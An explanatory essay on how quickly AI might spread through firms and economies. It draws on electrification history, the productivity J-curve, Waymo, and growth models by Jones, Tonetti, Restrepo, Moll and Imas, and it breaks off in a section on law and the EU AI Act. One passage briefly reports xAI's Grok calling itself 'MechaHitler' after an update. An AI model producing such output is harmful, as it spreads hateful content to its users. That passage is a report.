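The best-known study of slow diffusion is *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Owners had to place machines near the shafts, often on several floors, and the shafts kept turning even when only a few machines were in use.

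Many factory owners first used electricity by replacing the steam engine with a big motor that turned the same shafts. If power made up 3% of a factory's costs, a motor that cut the power bill by a third would lower total costs by only 1%. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. If the new layout let the same workers make 25% more, labour costs per item would fall by 20%. If wages were 40% of total costs, that alone would lower the total cost per item by 8%.

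The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half around 1920. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and the economist Paul David linked roughly half of the acceleration to the spread of motors.

Factory owners had good reasons to delay electrification. Their old buildings still worked, electricity was expensive until utilities built larger stations, and few engineers or architects knew how to design an electric factory. AI avoids much of this delay in offices because it runs on computers and networks that firms already have. However, firms still lack experience in organising work around it. Electrification therefore suggests that most of the benefit comes from redesigning work, but it is weaker evidence that the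 redesign must take 40 years.

### Why productivity can fall first

Redesigning work can make a firm look less productive for a while. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who produce $10 million of goods a year, and it assigns ten of them to spend three years redesigning how it operates instead of doing their usual work. Measured output falls to $9 million a year with the same staff, so productivity appears to fall by 10%. The ten employees are creating something valuable, but national statistics rarely count a better procedure as output.

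In the fourth year the employees return to their old jobs, and the new methods raise output to $11.5 million. The firm lost $3 million of output during the redesign and now gains $1.5 million a year, so it recovers the loss in two years. Official figures then overstate its improvement because they leave out the earlier investment. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9% above the official level if the figures had counted such hidden investment related to computers.

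Productivity can also fall while people learn to use a new technology. Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma* gives the example of long-distance telegraphs and telephones, which needed operators and engineers in the 1870s, when few people had the skills.

Firms can use the J-curve to excuse poor results, which may follow from either wise investment or the purchase of a useless product. A better test is whether the firms that reorganised first have pulled ahead of similar firms after several years. If they haven't, their hidden investment was probably worth little.

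### Access, regular use and reorganised work

Access to AI has spread very quickly. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023, 800 million in October 2025 and more than 900 million in February 2026. The last two figures undercut Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), that ChatGPT's growth had slowed sharply after the first curious users tried it. The two writers cited an increase from 100 million to only 200 million in about a year.

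But they also argue that access isn't the same as use, and this argument is stronger. Nearly a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on a given day. Use rose sharply after GPT-5 began choosing the right kind of model automatically. So a badly designed menu, which OpenAI could fix for everyone at once, caused part of what had looked like slow human learning.

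In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The blogger oliviahelens objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that a survey of adults misses AI that companies build into their own systems, and probably misses the heaviest individual users too. The figures are also more than two years old.

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. About 4% said yes in September 2023, and about 10% did two years later. The bureau then broadened the question from use in producing goods or services to use in any business function, which raised the share to about 18% without any sudden change in how firms worked. On the new question, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (August 2026).

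New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as few non-users remain. If $F$ is the share of firms using AI, the simplest such curve is

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-r(t-t_0)}}$$

where $t_0$ is the date when half of firms use it and $r$ sets the pace. A rise from 18% to 22% in eight months makes $r$ about 0.38 a year, so the share would pass 50% in a little over three years and 80% in about seven. Two survey results are a thin basis for a forecast, but they suggest years for some use of AI to become normal. A firm also counts as a user if one employee asks a chatbot to improve an advertisement.

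McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* comes closer to measuring whether firms have reorganised work. It found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But fewer than four in ten firms reported any effect on operating earnings, no more than the year before. Firms could be at the bottom of a J-curve, before the gains from reorganising appear, or competition may have forced them to pass the savings on to customers. The agents may also be less useful than firms hoped. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that AI can start an arms race between opposing lawyers. If both sides in a lawsuit use it to write twice as many arguments, the lawyers become more productive but their clients are no better off.

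Some professionals start using AI before their employers adopt it. AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use of AI among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in one year. An American Medical Association survey found that only about 12% of doctors in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The two figures for doctors are so far apart that the surveys must have measured different things or sampled different kinds of doctor. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan may prevent a mistake, but the appointment takes just as long and the hospital needs just as many doctors.

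Radiology is one profession where AI is still far from replacing workers. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Forecasts now show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan notes that this doesn't seem to be because radiologists beat AI at any particular skill, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

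### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the clearest modern example of a technology that worked in demonstrations long before people could use it.

| Year | Progress |
|---|---|
| 2004 | No vehicle finishes a 142-mile desert race held by DARPA, an American defence research agency |
| 2005 | Five vehicles finish a 132-mile desert course |
| 2009 | Google starts the project that later becomes Waymo |
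| 2020 | Waymo opens driverless rides to the public in Phoenix |
| 2022 | Driverless rides begin in San Francisco |
| 2024 | Service begins in Los Angeles, and Waymo provides about 50,000 paid rides a week in May |
| 2026 | Waymo operates in 15 American cities and reports more than 500,000 paid rides a week |

The dates for San Francisco and Los Angeles come from the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026), and the ride numbers come from UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. The latest ride number may be out of date. In *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, Herger (2026) suggests it could be nearly twice as high, based on Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleet sizes, which the company keeps secret.

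The AI system AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became better than any human within hours. A self-driving car can't learn this way when each mistake might kill someone. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that developers could let each version drive only a little more than the last, so the process took two decades.

Proving that a car is safe takes a very large number of miles. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. If a driverless car were exactly that dangerous, the chance that it would cover $n$ miles without a death is about $e^{-rn}$, where $r$ is the death rate per mile. That chance falls to 5% only after

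$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{1.2 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 250 \text{ million miles}$$

A test fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would need more than 11 years to cover that distance. A fleet of 3,000 would need less than five months, but a developer needs some evidence of safety before it can responsibly put 3,000 cars on the road. Developers can learn sooner from minor crashes, which are more common, and from simulations, though someone has to check that both predict deaths.

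AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours, so an AI that learned more efficiently could too. This is a good argument about learning, but the AI would still have to be proven safe. Society lets teenagers drive because it has decades of experience with the mistakes they make. A new AI driver might have a fault nobody has seen before, and an update could give that fault to every car in the fleet.

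Once Waymo's cars worked well enough, their use grew fast. Rides rose from 50,000 to 500,000 a week in roughly two years, doubling about every seven months. Americans take a few billion car trips a week. At that pace, Waymo would need five or six more years to provide a tenth of them, and about two million cars if each gave 25 rides a day.

Self-driving taxis also face obstacles unrelated to how well they drive. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's crash rate per mile has fallen every year since 2023, but its cars still can't pick up passengers at Los Angeles International Airport. Airport officials have said they will allow the cars after a new passenger train opens, but the train is years late. In San Diego, officials want more control over where the cars go, and other drivers complain that the cars take up public chargers.

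This history supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that testing dangerous technology takes a long time. It gives less support to their claim that adoption is slow, because much of the delay came from developing cars that could drive themselves, and passengers started using them quickly once they existed.

### The case for faster adoption

Supporters of a faster timeline can point out that the wait for new technology has shrunk over two centuries. Economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found in 2010 that a technology reached a country 45 years after its invention on average, and that newer technologies arrived sooner. AI fits this trend, since a new model can be available in most countries on its release date.

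In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon technologies arrived, but falling further behind in how intensively they used them. This historical trend supports forecasts of rapid access more than forecasts of rapid reorganisation. People can also reject something cheap and useful. Everett Rogers opens *Elements of Diffusion* with a health worker who spent two years urging families in a Peruvian village to boil their drinking water and persuaded only 11 of about 200, partly because local custom associated hot water with illness.

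A stronger argument is that AI workers could integrate themselves. New employees read the manuals, ask colleagues how things are done and become useful without anyone redesigning the firm. AI Futures Project argues that AI already fits into work in a similar way, with people consulting it as a lawyer might consult a paralegal. *Lab vs. Life*, which examines Narayanan and Kapoor's premises one by one, suggests that AI might adapt itself to a job, whereas firms had to change jobs to suit earlier technologies.

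AI would have an advantage over a human recruit. If each new employee needs six months to learn a firm's methods, a firm that hires 100 people pays for those six months 100 times. An AI system would need to learn the methods only once, because its copies would retain what it had learned. It could also suggest a better way to organise the work, which an electric motor couldn't do for a factory.

Much of what a firm knows isn't written down, so an AI would have to learn it from conversations and mistakes, and managers would have to give it access to confidential files. Replacing one worker at a time would also limit the gains, as it did when factories replaced their steam engines with electric motors but kept the old drive shafts. To gain more, the firm would have to test new ways of organizing its work. A hospital that changed how it discharged patients might have to wait a month to count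 how many came back. Ten such trials in a row would take about ten months, far less than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect but much longer than installing software.

Software companies provide some evidence of how well AI has integrated itself so far. In a September 2026 post, Narayanan writes that many now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. This is consistent with the studies of developers described earlier. He expects AI to take over any task people can specify, leaving them the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to define. Nothing about that work makes it obviously impossible for AI, and if AI learned to do it, his argument would be much weaker. The software evidence is therefore a better guide to the next few years than to AI that can do everything a remote employee can.

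New firms could also replace those that refuse to change, because a start-up designed around AI has no old departments to reorganise. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) discusses a Citadel Securities argument that slow institutions will prevent rapid displacement by AI. Its title refers to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who described how new firms drive out old ones.

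How fast new firms take business from established ones depends on what they need besides the technology. Uber began operating in New York in 2011 and was providing more trips than the city's yellow taxis by 2017. It could grow that fast because drivers already had cars and passengers already had phones. Online shops had to build warehouses and delivery networks and change how people shopped. Thirty years after Amazon sold its first book, online sales were only about 16% of American retail. An AI accounting firm might grow as quickly as Uber did, but an AI hospital would still need wards, nurses and patients willing to go there.

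AI Futures Project adds that the boldest users determine the pace of change, even if others are cautious. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an update, but millions of people kept relying on it. The adopters that matter most to the project's scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. The argument is persuasive where one organisation can affect everyone by moving fast, as when an AI company uses its models to build better ones. It is less persuasive for benefits that depend on many cautious organisations, because a hospital that adopts AI early can treat only its own patients.

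### Evidence that would count against each side

The two sides disagree about what would count as evidence. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider long timelines if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it largely automates more than half of AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept either as refuting their view, since they expect slow effects even when capabilities advance rapidly. In their guide, they say a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, but they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

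According to a commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has also said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special setup in 2025 or 2026. AI probably hasn't passed that test, since OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, although an assistant's usual chores are easier than these.

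The more direct evidence against slow diffusion would come from firms. The comparison with electricity would look wrong if many large employers handed whole departments to AI within two or three years and their costs fell sharply, especially if they included hospitals and banks. Firms less than five years old taking a large share of established markets such as accounting or insurance would also be evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

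AI's limited effect on firms' earnings in 2026 doesn't refute the case for rapid adoption, because today's agents still fail too often to work as ordinary employees. The case could be tested once AI can do nearly all of a remote worker's job, reliably and at a tenth of the cost. If most firms still used it only as a tool for their existing staff five years later, and no new competitors had overtaken them, it would be hard to maintain that capable AI integrates itself.

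## What AI could do to economic growth

If firms hand most of their work to AI, whether over three years or thirty, the effect on the whole economy will depend on what still limits production. Economists usually measure that effect with real gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, adjusted for price changes. In the United States, real GDP per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Forecasts for the 2030s range from almost no change in that rate to an economy that doubles every year. Much of the disagreement is about how hard it would be to replace the last human workers.

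### Growth when machines replace workers

In standard growth theory, a country can't grow for long just by adding machines, because it runs short of people to use them. For example, a country might have $250 billion of machines and buildings and produce $100 billion a year. If it invests a fifth of its output, and 5% of its machines and buildings wear out each year, it adds $20 billion, loses $12.5 billion and ends the year with 3% more machines and buildings.

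If the number of workers stays the same, economists typically assume that 1% more capital (machines and buildings) raises output by only about a third of 1%. When the country has doubled its capital to $500 billion, output has risen to $126 billion. The country invests a fifth of that, or $25.2 billion, but $25 billion of capital now wears out each year, so growth has almost stopped.

Now let machines do all the work. Twice as much capital then produces twice as much output, the country can invest $40 billion, and its capital still grows by 3% a year. The growth rate is

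$$g = sB - \delta$$

where $s$ is the share of output invested, $B$ is the yearly output from each dollar of capital, and $\delta$ is the share of capital that wears out. In the example that is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3%. Full automation by itself only keeps growth going. To speed it up, people have to invest more of what they produce or build more productive machines.

| Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth with 20% invested | Growth with 40% invested | Growth with 60% invested |
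|---|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | 3% | 11% | 19% |
| $0.80 | 11% | 27% | 43% |
| $1.60 | 27% | 59% | 91% |

If machines became 10% more productive each year, a country that kept investing a fifth of its output would go from 3% growth to 11% in just over seven years and to 27% in under fifteen. Automated research could shorten those times, because a richer economy can pay for more research, which improves machines further. AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction* quotes Stanford economist Charles Jones, who explains that ideas are nonrival. One person's use of a design leaves just as much of it for everyone else, so a single improvement can benefit every machine in the economy.

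Moll and Imas doubt that AI will bring double-digit growth soon, but they accept this reasoning. They write that anyone can get a growth explosion from an undergraduate textbook model by choosing parameter values that look innocuous. Growth has also accelerated before. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in Asterisk, Tamay Besiroglu points out that economies grow much faster now than before the industrial revolution, and that poor countries catching up with rich ones have often reached double digits. But those countries could copy existing technology, so their growth is better evidence that a society can cope with rapid growth than that the richest countries can achieve it.

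### Charles Jones's weak links

Since 1870 Americans have adopted electric light, engines, antibiotics, computers and the internet, and none of these visibly changed the long-run growth rate. Charles Jones infers from this that even impressive new technology may have little effect on total growth for some time, in an article for the summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* (summarised in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). It may even have taken all those inventions to keep growth at 2%. Jones has since taken leave from his university to work for Anthropic, according to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*.

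Charles Jones (2026) explains this in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* with weak links, another term for bottlenecks. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986 because rubber seals stiffened in the cold and leaked, and the quality of its other parts made no difference. Jones applies the same idea to computing. A desktop computer gives its owner about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive, partly because a person still has to decide what to calculate.

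Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out how much weak links could matter. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share $s$ of GDP, and nothing else changes, GDP is multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At an elasticity of one half, this is the Amdahl's law limit from earlier. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, which makes the remaining tasks even harder to do without.

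| What AI does without limit | GDP at elasticity 0.3 | At 0.5 | At 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work, a third of GDP | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of everything | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

At an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP by 19%, which is remarkably small. (Jones and Tonetti print 18%, but their formula gives 19%.) The estimate depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured for AI, and it leaves out anything the displaced office workers might do next. If they moved into the remaining jobs and doubled what those jobs produce, GDP would be about 2.4 times as large.

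### Jones and Tonetti's growth paths

In the full model, either a person or a machine can do each task, and firms switch to the machine when it becomes cheaper. A firm gains almost nothing when it first switches, because both options then cost the same, but it gains later as machines keep improving faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in American business have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people since 1950. They also calculate that 87% of the productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950.

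To estimate how much work firms had automated, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks and estimate the share of each that machines did in different years. It put the total at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They rightly call this measurement heroic. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the machines' estimated lead could be as small as 0.1 percentage points a year.

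They then simulate the future twice, once with machines improving as they have across American business and once with all machines improving as fast as those in the computer industry. In both cases, they assume that people get 0.5% better at their tasks each year, that the economy invests 20% of output, and that new ideas become harder to find. More output pays for more research, which improves machines and leads firms to automate more.

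| | Machines improve as in business overall | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income per person compared with steady 2% growth | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do everything | Growth explodes, but not for at least 75 years | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |

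Income cannot actually become infinite, so the last entry only marks the point where the model stops being useful. If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth instead eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people themselves improve. In the slower simulation, these futures look identical for 75 years, so decades of ordinary growth would be little evidence of whether an explosion was coming.

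Many people at AI companies expect AI to take over most cognitive work within a few years and then help build capable robots, but neither simulation describes this. In the faster one, growth rises smoothly from 4.2% at the start of the 2020s, a rate that didn't occur. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because the blogger thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) likewise attributes most of the gap between economists and AI researchers to weak links. The model is convincing about what happens while weak links remain, but much less informative about how quickly AI could remove them, because its pace of automation comes from history.

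### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that work whose productivity hardly rises, such as playing in a string quartet, grows more expensive as other work becomes more productive. Orchestras have to pay musicians enough to keep them from leaving for better-paid jobs, even though a quartet still takes four people as long to play as it did in Beethoven's time.

The same process can slow down a whole economy. Imagine 100 workers, 50 who make goods and 50 who care for people. Each produces one unit a year, and customers always want one unit of goods for each unit of care. Then machines make the goods workers ten times as productive.

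| Goods per worker | Workers making goods | Workers giving care | Units of each produced | Share of spending on care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 10 | 9 | 91 | 91 | 91% |
| 100 | 1 | 99 | 99 | 99% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |

The first tenfold improvement in goods productivity raises output by 82%, because most of the goods workers can become carers. The second raises it by only 9%, and all later improvements combined can add no more than 1%. From then on, the economy grows only as fast as carers become more productive or more numerous. After the first two improvements, care costs a hundred times as much as goods. This is the "disease", but nobody is worse off, because a day's pay buys as much care as before and far more goods.

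The example depends on two assumptions, that machines never learn to give care and that people won't accept more goods in place of it.

### Restrepo's bottleneck and supplementary work

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that computers, with robots where necessary, can eventually do any job if they have enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. An economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, such as producing energy, feeding people and maintaining infrastructure, unless that work becomes infinitely valuable. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount without holding growth back or becoming extremely expensive. He suggests that crafts, hospitality, judging court cases and academic economics might be supplementary.

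Restrepo shows that, in the long run, such an economy automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Output then grows at the same rate as computing power. He cites estimates that the world's computing power grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29% a year. If computing power grew at that pace once machines did all the bottleneck work, the economy would too. However, the model takes the growth of computing as given, when that growth would still require building chip factories and power stations. The model is therefore a better guide to the economy's long-run state than to how soon the economy would reach it.

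People would still earn wages in this economy, but no employer would pay a worker more than the cost of the computing needed to replace them. Wages would therefore stop rising with output, and labour's share of national income would fall towards zero.

In the example of goods and care, growth stops because care is a bottleneck. If people were content with a fixed amount of human care and spent the rest of their income on other things, care would be supplementary and growth could continue. Restrepo also argues that enough computing could make up for a missing human touch, since few parents would refuse a superhuman diagnosis for a sick child. That seems right for diagnosis, but it is less obvious for running a kindergarten class or comforting someone with dementia through the night, two of the tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades.

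Physical work could also stay a bottleneck. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) assumes that computers can't do some essential physical tasks at any price. Labour then keeps a share of income, and economic growth is a weighted average of the growth in computing and in physical work. If the two had equal weight, and computing grew by 29% a year while physical work didn't grow, the economy would grow by about 14% a year. Even that rate depends on an elasticity of substitution between computing and physical work of exactly one. With an elasticity below one, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, economic growth would slow until it matched the growth in physical work.

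### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas argue that growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years requires five things to hold at once, and that they probably won't all be true. Imas recently joined Google, though he and Moll say the article gives only their personal views.

Automation would have to be fast and reach the whole economy. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, doubts that it will. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* explains his view that AI learns quickly when success is easy to check but can only imitate average human behaviour at tasks such as hiring the right candidate. He puts the share of output exposed to AI at 5%. In 2024 he estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, while Aghion and Bunel changed some of his inputs and got 0.7 points. The best reply to Acemoglu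 is that imitating an average professional would be enough, because employers would have a strong reason to use AI if it did the job at a hundredth of the cost.

People would also have to keep spending heavily on the things that AI produces. If they spend the savings on personal services, land or other things that stay scarce, growth slows as it does in Baumol's example. Information technology fits this pattern. According to Charles Jones, computers are everywhere, but their prices have fallen so fast that technology's share of the economy has stayed at a few per cent. Investment could keep spending on automated goods high even after households have all they want, because companies could keep buying machines to make more machines for as long as it looked profitable.

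Growth also requires people to buy the output and firms to invest in producing it. When firms automate jobs, the money they no longer pay in wages becomes profit, which its owners can spend, invest or pay in tax. Demand therefore doesn't have to fall, although the writer Martin Ford, quoted in Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, argues that mass production must decline once automation takes away its customers' jobs. Demand could still fall short if owners save the profit while firms, seeing few customers, decide not to invest. Governments can respond by giving people money, so a shortfall in demand is a better reason to expect a bad recession than permanently slow growth.

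For growth to be fast, AI-driven cyberattacks would have to stay rare or mild. Charles Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring forward its dangers, because an attacker has to damage only one link. An attack on the payment system, for example, could stop sales in shops that were otherwise working. A single attack would still not end a boom. If an economy that would have grown by 15% lost 5% of its output, it would grow by about 9% that year and could recover the loss once engineers had repaired the damage. Growth would suffer more if attacks were frequent, or if firms were too frightened to connect AI to anything important.

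The last condition is that technology improves explosively because AI automates research. Anthropic's economists don't find this effect by 2030. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) find that faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1%, even in the most extreme case, because physical tasks hold it back. They add that this estimate is probably too low because their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

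But double-digit growth may not need explosive technology. In the simple model above, raising investment from 20% to 40% of output produces 11% growth without better machines, and Binder's yearly doubling relies on production methods from 2017. Both require machines to do essentially all the work, so they depend completely on the first condition even though they don't need the fifth.

The five conditions are also connected, so they are more likely to hold together than multiplying their separate probabilities would suggest. AI that could automate the whole economy could presumably do research too, and could help defend computer networks. If the conditions were independent and each had an even chance of holding, all five would hold only 3% of the time.

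Moll and Imas call the uncertainty enormous and don't present their 4–5% baseline as a forecast. They have bet that American real GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They would still win if growth reached 12%, even though that would contradict their view, so the bet mainly tests the boldest growth predictions.

### GDP and physical output

Real GDP can grow slowly while factories turn out vastly more things. Statisticians can't add cars to haircuts, so they weight the growth of each product by its share of spending:

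$$g_{\text{GDP}} \approx s_1 g_1 + s_2 g_2 + \dots$$

When a product becomes very cheap, its share of spending can fall almost as fast as its output grows. Suppose robot-made goods start at 10% of spending and their output doubles every year, while the output of everything else grows by 2% a year. With an elasticity of substitution of one half between the two, the production function used earlier gives these results.

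| Year | Robot-made goods compared with the start | Their share of spending | GDP growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 5.4% | 7.3% |
| 2 | 4 times | 2.8% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 8 times | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 32 times | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 0.01% | 2.0% |

After ten years the robots make a thousand times as many goods, but GDP is only 35% larger, compared with 22% if the whole economy had grown by 2% a year. The 35% figure is accurate, because households that already have a thousand robot-made chairs place almost no value on another.

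Binder's doubling time is for his fastest-growing economy, in which every industry expands at the same rate and the owners reinvest nearly everything. No product becomes plentiful compared with the rest, so relative prices stay the same and GDP would double along with steel and electricity. A forecast of 5% growth, by contrast, applies to an economy where people spend most of their income on housing, health care and other services, many of which still need human workers.

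Both figures could be right for a few years. If a machine economy started at 1% of GDP and doubled every year while its prices stayed the same, and everything else grew by 2%, GDP would grow by about 3% in the first year, 15% in the fifth and 24% in the sixth. After the first few years, GDP growth could stay near 5% only if the doubling stopped or machine prices collapsed.

Slow GDP growth could hide rapid change in the physical world. If one country learned to make a thousand times as many drones at almost no cost each, its GDP might hardly move, but its neighbours would be in far more danger. Electricity use, steel production and the number of working robots would show the change sooner. GDP also misses much of what people might gain from AI. Conversable Economist suggests that several extra decades of healthy life could matter more than faster growth.

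### What the forecasts assume

Economists and AI experts surveyed about the American economy expect major progress in AI but growth close to today's, according to the researchers' summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). If AI advances extremely rapidly by 2030, the respondents forecast growth of 3.5% a year for 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025, and about 10 million fewer jobs. Twenty years of growth at 3.5% instead of 2.4% would leave the economy about 24% larger.

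The most extreme of three scenarios by Korinek and colleagues has a larger gain than that by 2030. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios, which are meant to show what different beliefs about AI imply. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers about AI were close to the middle scenario.

Amodei's figure is higher than most economists'. According to Moll and Imas, he told The New York Times in February 2026 that AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year. They also cite the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that growth could reach 30% or more in the coming decade, and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, who advises people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s.

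| Source | Growth or gain | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Survey in Marginal Revolution, expected case | Close to today's 2.4% | Major AI progress without a break in economic trends |
| The same survey, rapid case | 3.5% a year by 2050 | Extremely rapid AI progress by 2030 |
| Jones and Tonetti, slower path | 2.5% a year in 2075 | Machines improve as in past decades |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% a year over 10 to 15 years | Capabilities explode, but not all five conditions hold |
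| Jones and Tonetti, faster path | 9.6% a year in 2040 | All machines improve as computers have |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | GDP 1.6% higher in 2030 than without AI | Small effects, close to Acemoglu's |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | GDP 8.3% higher in 2030 | Effects like those banks and consultancies predicted in 2023 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | GDP 32% higher in 2030, growing 15% a year | AI does almost half of today's cognitive work |
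| Bayesian Investor | At least 30% a year by 2040 | Automation comes much earlier than Jones expects |

Charles Jones co-authored both the model in which unlimited cognitive automation adds 19% to GDP and the Anthropic scenario in which automating about half of cognitive work adds 32%. The results differ partly because the Anthropic model uses an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 0.3, allows displaced workers to find other jobs, and allows the capital stock to grow. Reasonable modelling assumptions can therefore affect the estimate as much as how capable AI becomes.

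In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five people in cognitive occupations would be unemployed in 2030, and wages in those occupations would be 11.5% lower than without AI. Wages in other occupations, such as construction, would be 34% higher. Labour's share of national income would fall from 60% to 45%.

Growth of 15% in 2030 might not last. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid advances in robotics, which is largely why their analysis stops in that year. Once AI had taken over most office work, there would be little left for it to automate without robots, and growth would probably fall back. Amodei's 10–15% growth could therefore describe either a brief burst or decades of transformation, and a brief burst would depend far less on robots, factories and power stations.

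Almost all of the difference in GDP between Anthropic's three scenarios appears after 2027, so ordinary growth next year would be consistent with any of them.

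## Law, government and public consent

In the most extreme of Anthropic's scenarios, many office workers would be unemployed in 2030. An AI system could design a new benefit for them in an afternoon and write the software to pay it. A legislature would still have to vote to fund it, and the people paying for it would want a say first. Some of this delay is waste, but some exists so that people can object before a change affects them.

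### Where the time goes

Laws set some delays directly. A US agency that issues a major regulation usually gives the public 60 days to comment on a draft, and the final version normally takes effect at least 60 days after publication. Election schedules cause other delays. Americans elect the House of Representatives every two years, so a party that lacks the votes to pass a bill in January 2027 may have to wait until January 2029.

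Fixed periods like these are a small part of the time it takes to issue a regulation. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office found that 16 regulations it examined took about four years on average. The two 60-day periods would account for only 8% of that. If AI removed all the other delays, agencies could issue rules 12 times as fast. But some of those delays come from disagreement, which better analysis may not end. Even if an AI found a fair compromise within minutes, a party that expected to win the next election would have a reason to refuse it.

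People also need time to trust a change. In January 2014 the health service in England began sending households leaflets about care.data, a plan to copy patients' records from their family doctors into a central database. Copying records is quick, but many patients and doctors worried about who would see them. The health service postponed the plan in February, and the government abandoned it in July 2016. AI could have answered every patient's questions within a day, but the new database would still have had no history of keeping patients' information private.

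Slow administration can protect people too. In *Tom Davidson*, an interview by Gultasli, Davidson points out that officials who doubt whether an order for mass surveillance is legal will probably question it and delay carrying it out. A government staffed by fully obedient AI systems would waste less time but lose that protection.

### The EU AI Act from proposal to enforcement

The European Union's AI Act shows how these kinds of delay combine. It places its heaviest duties on the makers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. These makers must manage risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee the system.

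| Step | Dates | Time | What AI could shorten | How people can object |
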